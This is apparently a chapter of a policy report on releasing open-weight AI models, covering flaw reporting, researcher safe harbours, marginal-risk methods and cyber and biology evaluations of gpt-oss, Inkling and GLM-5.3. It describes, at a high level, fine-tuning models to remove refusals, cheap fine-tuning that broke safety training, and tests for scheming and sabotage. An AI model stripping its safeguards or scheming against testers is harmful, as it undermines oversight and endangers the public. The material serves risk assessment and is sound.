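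Scrutiny of published weights is most useful for protecting later models and other systems with the same weakness. In Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws*, Ruth Appel, one of the researchers behind a 2025 proposal for reporting AI flaws, explains that flaws often carry over between models with similar training data or designs. Researchers who find an attack on an open model can warn the provider of a hosted one, who can then fix the flaw for all users, though attackers can learn from the same work. For the open model itself, a finding is much more useful before the weights are released, which is one argument for staged release.

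### What testers need

A tester needs to know what the developer trained the model on and which dangers the developer has already checked for. Model cards, the documents that accompany a release, often leave this out. Access to the version from before safety training also helps, because the tester can then see what that training changed.

Models that cost less to run get the most outside attention. In August 2025, OpenAI offered $500,000 in prizes for finding flaws in gpt-oss-20b, a model that runs on most laptops with 16 gigabytes of memory, as Infosecurity Magazine reported. More than 5,900 people took part, according to MCML's *Top 20 in OpenAI’s Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025). One of the top twenty teams investigated weaknesses in safeguards that rely on a model reasoning about its safety rules. The contest did not cover the larger gpt-oss-120b, which needs 80 gigabytes, and Kimi K3.1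 Pro needs about $384,000 worth of chips. Outside researchers can therefore examine small models far more easily than large ones, where dangerous abilities are likely to appear first.

Grants can close part of this gap. In Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants*, the company offers up to $50,000 in credits per grant for safety research on open-weight models. The credits pay for Tinker, its hosted fine-tuning service. Suggested topics include:

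- training a model to get better at defending computers without getting equally better at attacking them;
- building filters that recognise hazardous training data even when someone has paraphrased it;
- finding out when fine-tuning on one narrow task causes bad behaviour in unrelated ones;
- estimating how much harm a motivated attacker could get from a model for a given amount of time, data and effort.

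An earlier Tinker programme, with grants starting at $5,000, supported university courses and a chemistry laboratory. Credits let a company support outside work cheaply, but the sponsor picks the projects, and researchers can spend the credits only on the sponsor's service. Credits therefore suit questions about fine-tuning better than an investigation of the sponsor.

Testers who find a flaw may not know where to report it. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, run by developers, security bodies and incident databases. Many of the researchers they spoke to did not know that the developers' systems existed. Only three of the 12 accepted anonymous reports. One of OpenAI's forms had seven fields, while the form from MITRE, an American research organisation, had 53. None of the 12 belonged to Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot or Zhipu, but the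 survey covered only prominent systems, so those companies may have their own. Several of the general systems also accept reports about any model.

Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that reporting a flaw that affects many models to a dozen organisations can take a day or more. Users of their tool, also called FLARE-AI, answer six required questions to produce a single report that they can send to every affected developer and database. When they released it in July 2026, the tool was still a demonstration and delivered reports to only a few organisations.

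Someone must also have a duty to act on the report. For a hosted model, that is clearly the provider. For an open model, the original developer may say that a later fine-tune caused the fault, and whoever made it may be an anonymous hobbyist. Laws such as the EU's AI Act are starting to require reports of serious incidents, but a reporting duty does not oblige anyone to repair copies of the model.

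### Safe harbours and bounties

The terms of service that companies write to stop criminals often forbid safety testing too. A researcher who tries to get weapon instructions out of a chatbot to warn its maker may lose their account or be sued. A research safe harbour is a company's promise not to punish people who do such testing in good faith.

In 2024, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed that AI companies promise not to sue researchers who test their models and follow their disclosure rules, and not to suspend their accounts for the testing. One worry is that a fraudster could pose as a researcher. Longpre and colleagues suggested that companies let trusted universities or non-profits vouch for testers, or at least give suspended researchers a transparent way to appeal. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in support.

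Companies had suspended some researchers without warning or explanation. Longpre and colleagues wrote that testers had also begun choosing milder experiments and sharing their results only with close contacts. They based this wider picture on informal conversations among themselves and with colleagues, so it is good evidence that the problem exists but not of how common it is.

Longpre and a larger group extended the idea in Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025), which lays out a checklist for people who test models in good faith, steps for companies, including legal protection and rewards for finding flaws, and a central body to pass standard reports to everyone affected. FLARE-AI is an early attempt at the reporting part.

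Developers' own promises in 2026 still mostly concern computer security. Thinking Machines' *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* is typical. The company will not sue over accidental, good-faith violations, and it waives any terms that would prevent a tester from disclosing a problem. If someone else sues, it will take reasonable steps to make clear that it had authorised the work. In return, testers must keep their findings confidential until both sides agree on disclosure. The company pays no rewards. But the policy protects people who find holes in the company's systems and services, and it excludes work on the model's behaviour: "This policy does not cover model safety issues." Someone who gets the company's model to produce dangerous instructions must write to a different address, without the same promise.

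IBM (2025) likewise defines protected research as the search for security flaws. Anthropic's disclosure policy covers tests of its information systems and asks researchers to coordinate the timing of publication, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. OpenAI rewards outsiders who report security bugs, but it tests model behaviour partly through a network of researchers it selects and commissions. Since 2022, the US Justice Department has had a policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research, but that policy may not cover all research on AI.

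HackerOne (2026), which runs bug-reporting programmes for other organisations, offered a broader approach in January. Organisations that adopt its AI safe harbour agree to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, take no legal action over it, and grant limited exemptions from their terms. HackerOne did not name any developer that had adopted it in the announcement.

Bounties give outsiders permission to look for flaws and pay them for what they find. Anthropic has run a flaw bounty with HackerOne, and OpenAI's $500,000 contest worked in much the same way. Bounties attract people who would not otherwise look, though the sponsor decides which model and which kinds of flaw it will pay for.

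People who test downloaded weights depend less on these promises, because they have no account to lose. Some legal risks remain, and a developer cannot waive criminal law. Someone who checks whether an image generator will produce child sexual abuse material may commit a crime if it does. Only one of the 12 reporting systems in the *FLARE-AI* survey gave guidance on such material. The new tool includes a question about it at the start and directs people to the authorities instead of accepting the files.

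### Defenders who need their own copy

When hackers break into a hospital, investigators may have to examine patient records, stolen passwords and the intruders' software on a network disconnected from the internet. A hosted model might also refuse to analyse an attack because the request looks like a request to commit one. Investigators can run a downloaded model offline and adapt it to the task. Tse and colleagues add that defenders with their own copy depend less on a few closed providers.

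Attackers can download the same model on the same day as defenders. Defenders gain more if they get it first, and Anthropic tried to arrange this with Project Glasswing. Trusted organisations used its restricted Mythos model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Fasano and colleagues estimate that these organisations had about five months before GLM-5.3 brought similar abilities to everyone. They accept that GLM-5.3 can help defenders too. Defenders outside Glasswing had to wait for a model like it.

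### Would vetted access be enough?

Glasswing also supports the main objection to publishing weights for scrutiny, because its members found those vulnerabilities in a model that Anthropic had not published. OpenAI and Anthropic have also given government researchers access to their models, and CyberScoop reports that the researchers found previously unknown vulnerabilities and attack techniques. People noticed that GPT-4o encouraged self-harm without having its weights. If a developer can get most of the findings from chosen testers and customers it can monitor, the remaining findings may not justify a release that it cannot undo.

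Thinking Machines argues that hosted fine-tuning provides most of the benefits of openness while leaving the provider in control. The company would give vetted safety researchers deeper access to study a model's internals. It sells hosted fine-tuning, so it has a stake in this argument, but it also publishes weights. Hosted fine-tuning also has risks. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which fine-tuning a closed OpenAI model on ten examples, costing less than $0.20 through OpenAI's own service, compromised the model's safety training.

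The reply to the objection is that a company that chooses its own testers can favour people it knows, turn down those likely to embarrass it, and steer the work. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues reported a strong impression among researchers that knowing someone at OpenAI improved an applicant's chances, and that people without connections sometimes heard nothing back. Some members of OpenAI's network of testers work as little as five to ten hours a year.

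The people left out may be the best placed to find certain faults. A company that picks testers from leading American and British institutions will have few who can check its model in Hausa or Khmer, languages in which safety training is often weakest. Gomes also argues that in poorer countries, downloading a small model and running it on ordinary servers may be the only way to adapt AI locally without depending on a foreign provider. This argument supports publishing small models more than the largest ones, which few institutions in those countries could run.

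Gomes also warns that restrictions push people towards unmonitored tools. The evidence includes chip smuggling and employees using chatbots their companies have banned, but we can infer little from either about what safety researchers do when a developer refuses them access. Gomes accepts that subsidised access to monitored alternatives would keep more of the activity auditable.

An independent body could choose the testers, much as Longpre and colleagues suggested for vouching, and the testers could examine the weights while the developer can still act on what they find. This would answer much of the complaint about favouritism, but the body would still have to turn some people away, and the developer would still have to agree to give access. Zhipu would probably not have invited Anthropic or a US government agency to test GLM-5.3, but they did not need an invitation because the weights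 were public.

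## Estimating the added risk before release

The outside groups that assessed GLM-5.3 published their findings after Zhipu had released the weights, too late to affect that release. A developer that wants such evidence in time has to produce it before release. It also has to decide what to compare the model with, because a model is more dangerous if it supplies information that people can't already find in a library.

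### Marginal risk in six steps

Marginal risk is the harm a release adds beyond what existing models and tools already make possible. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, adapted a method from computer security to estimate it. They take one kind of misuse at a time and ask about six things:

1. The threat: who would do what, by which method and with what resources?
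2. Existing risk: how much of this harm happens without open models?
3. Existing defences: what already prevents or limits it?
4. Evidence of added risk: what can someone do with the model that they could not do before?
5. Ease of defence: how well could defenders adapt?
6. Uncertainty and assumptions: what has to be true for the other answers to hold?

They checked seven published studies of misuse against this list and found six of them incomplete. For example, researchers had shown that open models give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but the same information was on the internet. The studies may still have been right about the danger, but on their own they did not establish that open models had increased it.

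Attacks on software make a good worked example because Kapoor and colleagues assessed part of the risk in early 2024 and the answer has since changed. A lone hacker, a small group or a government agency could use a downloaded model to find weaknesses in common software and break in through them. Kapoor and colleagues assessed only the first step, finding the weaknesses.

The risk was already high. Attackers have long had fuzzers, which feed a program strange inputs until it crashes, and free toolkits such as Metasploit. They also need only one unrepaired flaw, while defenders have to deal with all of them. Companies defend themselves by running the same tools on their own software, paying outsiders to report bugs, and layering their protections so that one flaw does not expose everything.

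Evidence that open models added risk was limited in 2024. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which criminals had successfully used an open model to find vulnerabilities. Sellers on the dark web advertised tools for finding them, but it was unclear whether these used open models. The provider of a closed model might not have detected such use either, since security engineers and attackers make the same requests. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk to be low.

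By October 2026 there was stronger evidence. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes tests on Firefox by the research group Epoch AI. Mozilla publishes the browser's security fixes some time before users receive them. Using about $1,000 of computing, the open model GLM-5.3 worked backwards from the fixes to the flaws and compromised six recent versions. Loading a web page was enough to let the attacker read a victim's files and steal their saved passwords. The experiment shows that such attacks are possible but doesn't measure how many attackers are carrying them out. The delay in delivering fixes was also a known weakness before AI, so a full estimate would compare what an attacker could do with GLM-5.3 to what the same attacker could do with an older open model or none.

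Kapoor and colleagues were fairly optimistic about ease of defence. Researchers had used language models to extend the coverage of a popular fuzzer, and defenders can observe their own systems from the inside. Delivering fixes sooner is also a simple remedy for the Firefox attack.

The assessment's assumptions explain why its conclusion is now dated. Kapoor and colleagues assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and pay to use them, and that better models would not dramatically shift the balance between attack and defence. The last assumption now looks weakest. Zhang cites early polling in which experts leaned towards thinking that AI favours attackers, at least in the short term.

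Kapoor and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about sexual images of real people made without their consent. They found that even in 2024, open image generators added considerable risk, because anyone could fine-tune one on images of a particular person and many ran on a laptop or phone. An overall risk rating for a model would hide such differences between kinds of misuse.

### Testing the version an attacker would have

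Before 2025, developers of open models mostly reported how often a model refused harmful requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that these refusal rates describe the version the developer ships, which a determined attacker will not use.

Human experts score roughly 20% on a set of written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. The version of gpt-oss that OpenAI planned to release scored zero because it refused to answer. After further training, the model scored higher than the experts.

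In worst-case fine-tuning, the developer acts as the attacker, training its own model for harm, measuring the result and keeping the altered weights private. The developer can stop once the model no longer refuses harmful requests, or can also train it to be better at the dangerous subject.

### gpt-oss in biology and cybersecurity

According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI asked two questions before releasing the models in August 2025. The first was whether attackers could fine-tune the larger model to reach "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. The second was whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. Under OpenAI's safety policy, a model has High capability in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

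Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker who had strong technical skills, specialist data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but could not build such a model from scratch. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good answers. Rewarding the model for complying with unsafe requests brought its refusals close to zero without reducing its general ability.

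For biology, OpenAI's researchers also trained gpt-oss to search the web and gave it public and private collections of expert questions. Early tests had shown that it was weakest at spotting mistakes in laboratory procedures, so they used another OpenAI model, o3, to insert errors into real procedures and trained gpt-oss to find them.

They compared the result with a version of o3 that did not refuse requests, as a stand-in for what attackers might get by tricking a hosted model. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High. They also compared it with the leading open-weight models of the time: DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking.

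| Biology test | Altered gpt-oss against o3 | Altered gpt-oss against open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical know-how that textbooks leave out | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Errors in published laboratory procedures | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Written questions on creating a threat | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Troubleshooting 52 unpublished procedures | Worse | Clearly better than all three |
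| Four tests by the non-profit SecureBio | About equal on average | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web search |

The altered model still fell short of human experts at finding errors in procedures, even with the extra training.

In cybersecurity, the attack barely worked. Wallace and colleagues trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the solver breaks into a system to find hidden text. Its score on harder, professional challenges rose slightly, by less than the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. No model succeeded on any of five simulated networks without hints. Removing refusals could not help, because the original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks. Web search hardly helped either, because the model ignored it 74% of the time and found something useful only 4% of the time. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as giving up on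 a promising approach too early.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that the altered model did not reach High in either field. Wallace and colleagues judged the marginal risk to be small but acknowledged that the release might slightly increase what open models could do in biology.

The test was demanding because the simulated attackers had OpenAI's own training methods. But Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the rival models, so the comparison understates what people could already do with those models and overstates how much gpt-oss adds. This makes a conclusion of small added risk safer, but it also means that nobody measured the true baseline, which is the worst that an attacker could make of DeepSeek R1 or Kimi K2. They also note that their data was fairly small and included no newly discovered real-world software flaws, and that they gave the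 model only basic tools. Their cybersecurity finding applies to a model from August 2025 and is weak evidence about the open-weight models of late 2026.

### Inkling and its four outside testers

Thinking Machines assessed its open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small in July 2026. Neither was among the most capable models of the time, so the company mainly asked whether they would add material risk beyond existing open-weight models. It also considered whether their handling of images and sound, or the ease of customising them, would make harmful abilities easier to use.

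Its own staff tested what the models knew about weapons and hacking and whether they could apply that knowledge in realistic settings. They also asked the models directly for harmful content, sometimes with tools available to the model. Finally, they gave the models harmful prompts alongside innocent ones that looked similar, in 17 languages and in text, images and audio. The results were in line with those of other open-weight models.

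Four organisations had early access to the models. Scale AI looked for general misuse, and Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users about subjects such as suicide and eating disorders. FAR.AI tried to get the models to help with weapons and cyberattacks. Apollo Research looked for scheming, sabotage and signs that the models could detect that they were being tested. None of them found abilities that would meaningfully increase real-world risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. Those that examined safeguards did not find them meaningfully weaker than the safeguards of those existing models.

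Thinking Machines then fine-tuned versions to comply with harmful requests and repeated the weapons and hacking tests. These versions gave no new help and remained comparable to existing open-weight models.

The outside testers make this assessment broader than OpenAI's, but its fine-tuning was milder. Thinking Machines describes training the model only to comply, whereas OpenAI also trained for skill. The result therefore covers what someone could do by removing the refusals, but not what a team with expert data could achieve. The company gives no scores and does not name the models it used for comparison, so readers cannot check its "comparable" finding without running the tests themselves.

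### How the assumed attacker changes the answer

OpenAI tested what a well-funded team could do with its model, while Thinking Machines tested what someone able to remove refusals could do. Both choices are defensible, but they produce different estimates of the added risk. Zhang reviewed the safety policies of twelve developers and found little agreement on which attackers to consider. The start-up Magic described a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing. Others wrote only "low-skilled" or "well-resourced". DeepSeek and MiniMax, which publish weights and so have the least control after release, had said very little in public about possible attackers.

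Zhang proposes describing an attacker by six attributes, each with four or five levels. This distinguishes attackers more finely than sorting them into four tiers by their overall means, because an attacker can be strong in one respect and weak in another, as Zhang's two examples show.

| Attribute | Lowest to highest level | Radicalised graduate researcher | Small criminal group |
|---|---|---|---|
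| Skill with AI | Writes prompts; invents new methods | Can run their own copy of a model | Can build tools around a model |
| Knowledge of the field | None; mastery | Graduate training in microbiology | Knows the basic concepts |
| Organisation | Alone; a lasting institution | Alone | Five people with an informal leader |
| Facilities | Public resources; large private sites | Shared university laboratory | Rented servers and bought hacking tools |
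| Money | Under $1,000; over $10 million | Under $1,000 | $50,000 to $1 million |
| Time | Under a day; over six months | One to six months | One day to a week |

A quiz on biological facts would show little about how much a model could help a researcher who already knows the biology. Zhang suggests testing whether it helps people with doctoral training plan a project. For criminals who know little about their target, testers should measure whether the model speeds up research on the target over several sessions. A model that does badly at helping plan a biology project might still do well at helping research a target.

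These assumptions also affect how to read a score. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. Someone searching downloaded code for flaws can make that many attempts unnoticed, but on a bank's live network the failures would probably raise an alarm. Zhang cites work by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in which models succeeded at more hacking tasks when testers let them generate more text, which costs more, so a low-budget test can underestimate what a well-funded attacker could do.

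### What trials with people add

Most of these tests measure what a model can do alone, but much of the worry is about what a person could do with its help. Researchers test this with uplift trials, in which they give some participants a model and compare their performance with that of participants who don't have one.

Zhang describes a March 2026 study by Scale AI, SecureBio, the University of Oxford and UC Berkeley. Novices answered biosecurity questions, some using several leading models and others using ordinary internet search. Those using the models were about four times as accurate.

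A trial in a real laboratory had a less alarming result. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to work with or without AI models. The models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks.

Both findings can be true because answering a question takes information, while laboratory work also takes manual skill and a sense of why an experiment has failed. In 2024, after two early studies had found that language models gave people no significant advantage over the internet in finding the information needed for a biological attack, Kapoor and colleagues suggested that information might not be the main barrier. The March trial suggests that models have since become much better than a search engine at supplying that information, and the laboratory trial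 suggests that other barriers remained.

The laboratory result is the best evidence against the idea that a chatbot enables a beginner to make a weapon, but it has limits. A trial of 153 people can miss a modest effect. The participants were novices, so the result does not cover Zhang's graduate researcher. The trial also used models from mid-2025, and developers had released stronger ones by the time the results came out.

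A study whose control group has only internet search measures what AI adds in total. To measure what releasing one more open-weight model adds, the control group would need access to the best open-weight model already available.

### How far open models trail closed ones

If open-weight models trail closed ones by a steady interval, today's closed models show what people will soon be able to download. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, put the gap in hacking ability at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

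AISI paired each open model with a closed one that performed about as well and counted the months between their releases. On 70 short tasks from novice to expert level, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 from June 2026 matched Claude Opus 4.6 from February. It did less well on longer attacks against simulated company networks, where it matched Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests. The networks also had no active defenders, so success there does not guarantee success against a well-protected company.

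Later measurements are close to this range. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. On December 8, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the gap had "broadly held". Mythos 5 came out in June, four to five months before Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights. Across all subjects, CAISI found GLM-5.2 similar to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was about six months older.

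A single estimate of how many months a model trails the best ones can hide large differences between tasks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome. The best models gained the most serious kind of control, the ability to run any code, in an average of 20 cases, while Kimi K3 did so in none. Yet in one of ten attempts, Kimi K3 completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, an attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

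Even if the gap between open and closed models stays the same, the risk from open models can grow as closed models improve. On December 1, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had broken into AISI's hardest simulated network in every completed run. The network has stronger security, and its designers had not planted a way in. If the gap holds, someone could release an open-weight model with similar ability by mid-2027.

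### Small steps and long chains

A series of releases can add a lot of risk even if each one adds little. Suppose every new open-weight model scores three points higher than the last on a 100-point test of dangerous skills, and the margin of error is four points. Each developer can honestly report no clear increase, but after ten releases the score has risen by 30 points. Wallace and colleagues warn of this problem and recommend judging absolute risk as well as marginal risk.

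An absolute limit, such as OpenAI's High threshold, solves this problem for one company because it stays fixed while the comparison models improve. Tse and colleagues argue that developers of open-weight models should set lower limits than closed developers do, because they will have no monitoring or filters to reduce the risk after release. They also note that there are no agreed thresholds for open-weight models yet. If each company chooses its own, the most permissive limit becomes the effective limit for everyone.

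The argument that others have already released something similar has the same weakness. Thinking Machines relied on it in part when releasing Inkling, noting that people could already download models of comparable or greater strength. This is often true of a single release, since the other models would have remained available without Inkling. But Inkling then becomes part of the baseline for the next developer, who can make the same argument, and no developer has to answer for the combined risk.

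The argument also holds only if the earlier model is a real substitute. An article in Lawfare agrees that "the genie is out of the bottle" in AI hacking. But the evaluation it cites found that the open-weight Kimi 2.5 was competitive on structured security tasks and weaker at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, so only some hacking abilities were already openly available.

Capability scores also don't measure price. AISI found that on tasks both models solved every time, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. A model that makes no new kind of misuse possible can therefore still let a criminal do more than 40 times as much for the same money. Thinking Machines was right to consider ease of use as well as ability, and Wallace and colleagues concede that they looked only at test scores.

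### Disputed baselines and the limits of testing

People who agree on every test result can still disagree about marginal risk, because it depends on what a new model is compared with. When GLM-5.3 appeared, Anthropic's Mythos had already shown similar hacking skills, so GLM-5.3 added nothing compared with the capabilities of existing models. But Anthropic had limited Mythos to trusted organisations. Fasano and colleagues compared GLM-5.3 with what criminals could get without safeguards, and concluded that it significantly increased the abilities available to them.

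AISI and CAISI turn off the safeguards of closed models when they test them, so their results compare raw ability. Criminals cannot turn those safeguards off, though some may get around them. Kapoor and colleagues therefore caution against treating closed models as safe by default, and recommend examining how well their safeguards work. An assessor can address part of the dispute by reporting results against several baselines: no AI, the best open-weight model, and the best closed model with its safeguards on. Zhang also wants developers to state publicly, before testing, which attackers they assume, much as medical researchers preregister trials, so that they cannot pick a convenient comparison afterwards.

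A failed attack may only mean that the testers were not skilled enough. Zhang quotes machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators that tests can show a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe." In February 2026, Anthropic said that even after extensive testing it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. Once a model's weights are public, better attack methods found later raise the risk from every existing copy.

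Worst-case fine-tuning reduces this uncertainty, because a developer's own engineers should find most of what a typical attacker would. It works best when the altered model falls far below the risk threshold and worst when it comes close, so testers can leave a margin and treat a close result as though the model had crossed the threshold. A margin doesn't cover kinds of misuse that nobody thought to test, and Kapoor and colleagues accept this as a limit of their framework. They also point out that the framework provides no way to weigh marginal risk against the benefits of a release or the downsides of withholding one.

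## Deciding how far to open a model

A developer deciding whether to publish a model has to judge both how much risk the model adds and what outsiders would gain. It can also choose from several levels of access between internal use and public weights. In 2026, two developers of open-weight models explained how they make this choice. Thinking Machines published its method in July, and Zhipu, under its international name Z.AI, published one with Concordia AI in November. Between those publications, Zhipu held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability, so readers can compare its method with what it did.

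### Four dimensions and three zones

Tse and colleagues wrote the Concordia AI and Z.AI framework for open-weight models that approach or match the best available models in a dangerous field. They begin with the benefits of open weights: outside scrutiny, research, wider use, and less concentration of power in a few companies and countries. In their view, these benefits justify looking for a safe way to publish, but they don't determine whether to publish any particular model. To judge that, they consider four dimensions:

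- Deployment environment is where people will run the model, under which rules and with what oversight. A provider sets many of these conditions for a hosted model, while a downloaded copy may end up in a hospital, a bank or somebody's bedroom.
- Threat source is whoever or whatever could trigger harm. It includes criminals, careless fine-tuners and faults in the model itself.
- Enabling capability is the ability that makes a particular harm possible. For open weights, it includes whatever a well-resourced actor could add by fine-tuning.
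- Societal resilience is how well a society can withstand harm and recover from it. It improves when, for example, companies that make DNA to order check what their customers are asking for.

The danger a release creates depends on the environment, the threats and the model's capability. A model crosses the threshold when that danger exceeds what a society can absorb, which depends on the society's resilience. Tse and colleagues recommend judging these dimensions together instead of setting a pass mark for each, so good defences can partly make up for a dangerous capability.

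A model may be too dangerous to publish this year but acceptable next year, even if its weights don't change, because defenders have improved. Resilience is hard to apply as a test, though, because the framework refers to the resilience of "the receiving society", and public weights reach every society at once. Attackers can use the same downloaded model against a clinic with no security staff and a bank with hundreds. Judging a release by the least prepared societies would rule out many frontier models, but judging it by the best prepared would leave the others to bear the damage.

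The overall judgement places a model in one of three zones.

| Zone | Judgement of the risk | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even after others strip out the safeguards | Publishes the weights with documentation and watches for reports of harm |
| Yellow | Tolerable only with further measures | Restricts or stages access, for example through an API, vetted researchers or downloads for approved users |
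| Red | Unacceptable | Suspends or postpones the release and reassesses the model |

If new evidence moves a published model into the red zone, the developer cannot withdraw it and can only help others to defend themselves.

### Why the limits are lower for open weights

Suppose a company offers a model through an API and stops nine out of ten attempts to misuse it. If it publishes the weights, it can no longer stop those nine, and ten times as many attempts may go ahead. To keep the expected harm the same, the company would have to publish a less dangerous model. Tse and colleagues set lower limits for open weights than for API access for much the same reason, and because more kinds of attacker can use public weights.

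The difference is greatest in the yellow zone. A hosted provider would normally manage a yellow model by checking customers' identities, filtering requests and watching accounts, but none of this works on a downloaded copy. A yellow model therefore has to stay under some form of controlled access until a new assessment moves it into the green zone. The limits may rise over time if outside communities prove good at finding threats.

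The framework also scales testing to the model's strength. A model that exceeds the best closed ones needs the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit, while a model far below them needs only light checks. Developers should repeat the relevant tests after any material change in training, tools or type of release.

### The most open option the evidence supports

Thinking Machines has a simpler rule: at each step, choose the most open option that the evidence supports, and let each release inform the next. This is a form of staged release, in which a developer widens access gradually and decides at each step whether to continue. Where OpenAI staged GPT-2 by size, Thinking Machines would give the same model to more and more people, each group for a different purpose:

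- Selected defenders get hosted access, so they can find weaknesses and repair systems before attackers have the model.
- Vetted defenders fine-tune the model on the provider's servers to build tools that detect and block attacks.
- Vetted safety researchers study the model's internals under controlled conditions, which Thinking Machines compares to crash-testing cars.
- The public uses the model while the provider looks for kinds of misuse that may appear once the controls come off.

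The company can later release the weights publicly, but it does not assume that it will. It may stop at hosted fine-tuning and reconsider when defences have improved.

Thinking Machines acknowledges that defenders learn by working with capable models, but that every expansion of access under this plan also lets in more potential abusers. Moving slowly also has a drawback, because what defenders learn from one model goes out of date as stronger ones appear.

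The two methods can lead to different decisions about a model that is dangerous but no more so than its rivals. Thinking Machines published Inkling largely because people could already download models at least as strong. Tse and colleagues also compare a model with what is already available, but they would suspend the release of any model that crosses a red line.

Neither method includes the numbers that would make it binding. Thinking Machines admits that it has not settled what evidence justifies moving to the next stage, how uncertainty should affect the decision, what should make a company pause, or how to measure whether defenders are ready. It promises a fuller framework with stop conditions. Tse and colleagues don't give the test scores or probabilities that separate their zones, so two honest developers could put the same model in different zones, and a developer eager to publish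 could pick the zone first and find the reasons afterwards. Both methods leave the final decision to the company that stands to gain from the release.

### The release of GLM-5.3

On 14 August 2026, Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 and said it would publish the weights about two weeks later, after assessing the model's security risks and strengthening its safeguards. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that selected launch partners would get access first, and that only verified users would get the most sensitive cybersecurity functions. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told them that, to the best of his knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had publicly cited safety as a reason to delay releasing weights before. Wagner is not an independent source, because Concordia AI later wrote the framework with Zhipu.

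According to SiliconANGLE's *Z.ai debuts GLM-5.3 with long-horizon coding, cybersecurity upgrades* (2026), subscribers to Zhipu's coding service could use the model on the day it was announced. Tse and colleagues write that vetted security partners tested the model first, and that broader access and the API came later. Any head start the partners had over subscribers must therefore have come before the announcement or consisted of functions that ordinary subscribers lacked.

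Cornelißen (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that the weights appeared on Hugging Face on 28 August. Zhipu had published a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash, the day before.

In its model card, *GLM-5.3* (2026), Zhipu wrote that the model's cyber capability "developed faster than we expected." According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026), an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Zhipu deliberately added exercises that rewarded the model for finding security flaws, but had not intended it to improve so much at exploiting them.

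Zhipu's own tests show the difference between the two skills.

| Test | What the model has to do | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Find known flaws in source code and confirm them | 77.2% | 80.0% | 84.5% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench | Develop attacks from flaws in real software | 24.4% | 32.2% | 54.4% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
| ExploitGym | Complete as many of 869 attack-development tasks as possible, with six hours for each | 39 | 70 | 130 | 247 | 293 |

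The model card lists the Anthropic model's scores under the name Fable 5, while Baptista and Chen attribute the same scores to Mythos 5, a version of Fable 5 without its cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only to vetted organisations.

All five models are close together at finding flaws, so CyberGym is little help with the decision. The other two tests matter more. GLM-5.3 more than doubled its predecessor's score on both, though it stayed well behind the closed models. In a later evaluation, published on 30 October, Japan's AI Safety Institute also found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

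All of the improvement came from further training on the same base model as GLM-5.2. CAISI dates the open release of GLM-5.2 to 16 June and judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. Anyone with the weights, enough computing power and Zhipu's training methods could therefore have attempted the same training that summer. This shows why Tse and colleagues want developers to measure what a well-resourced actor could extract from a model. An assessor who looked only at GLM-5.2's 24.4% score on ExploitBench would have underestimated what its release made possible.

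### What two weeks could achieve

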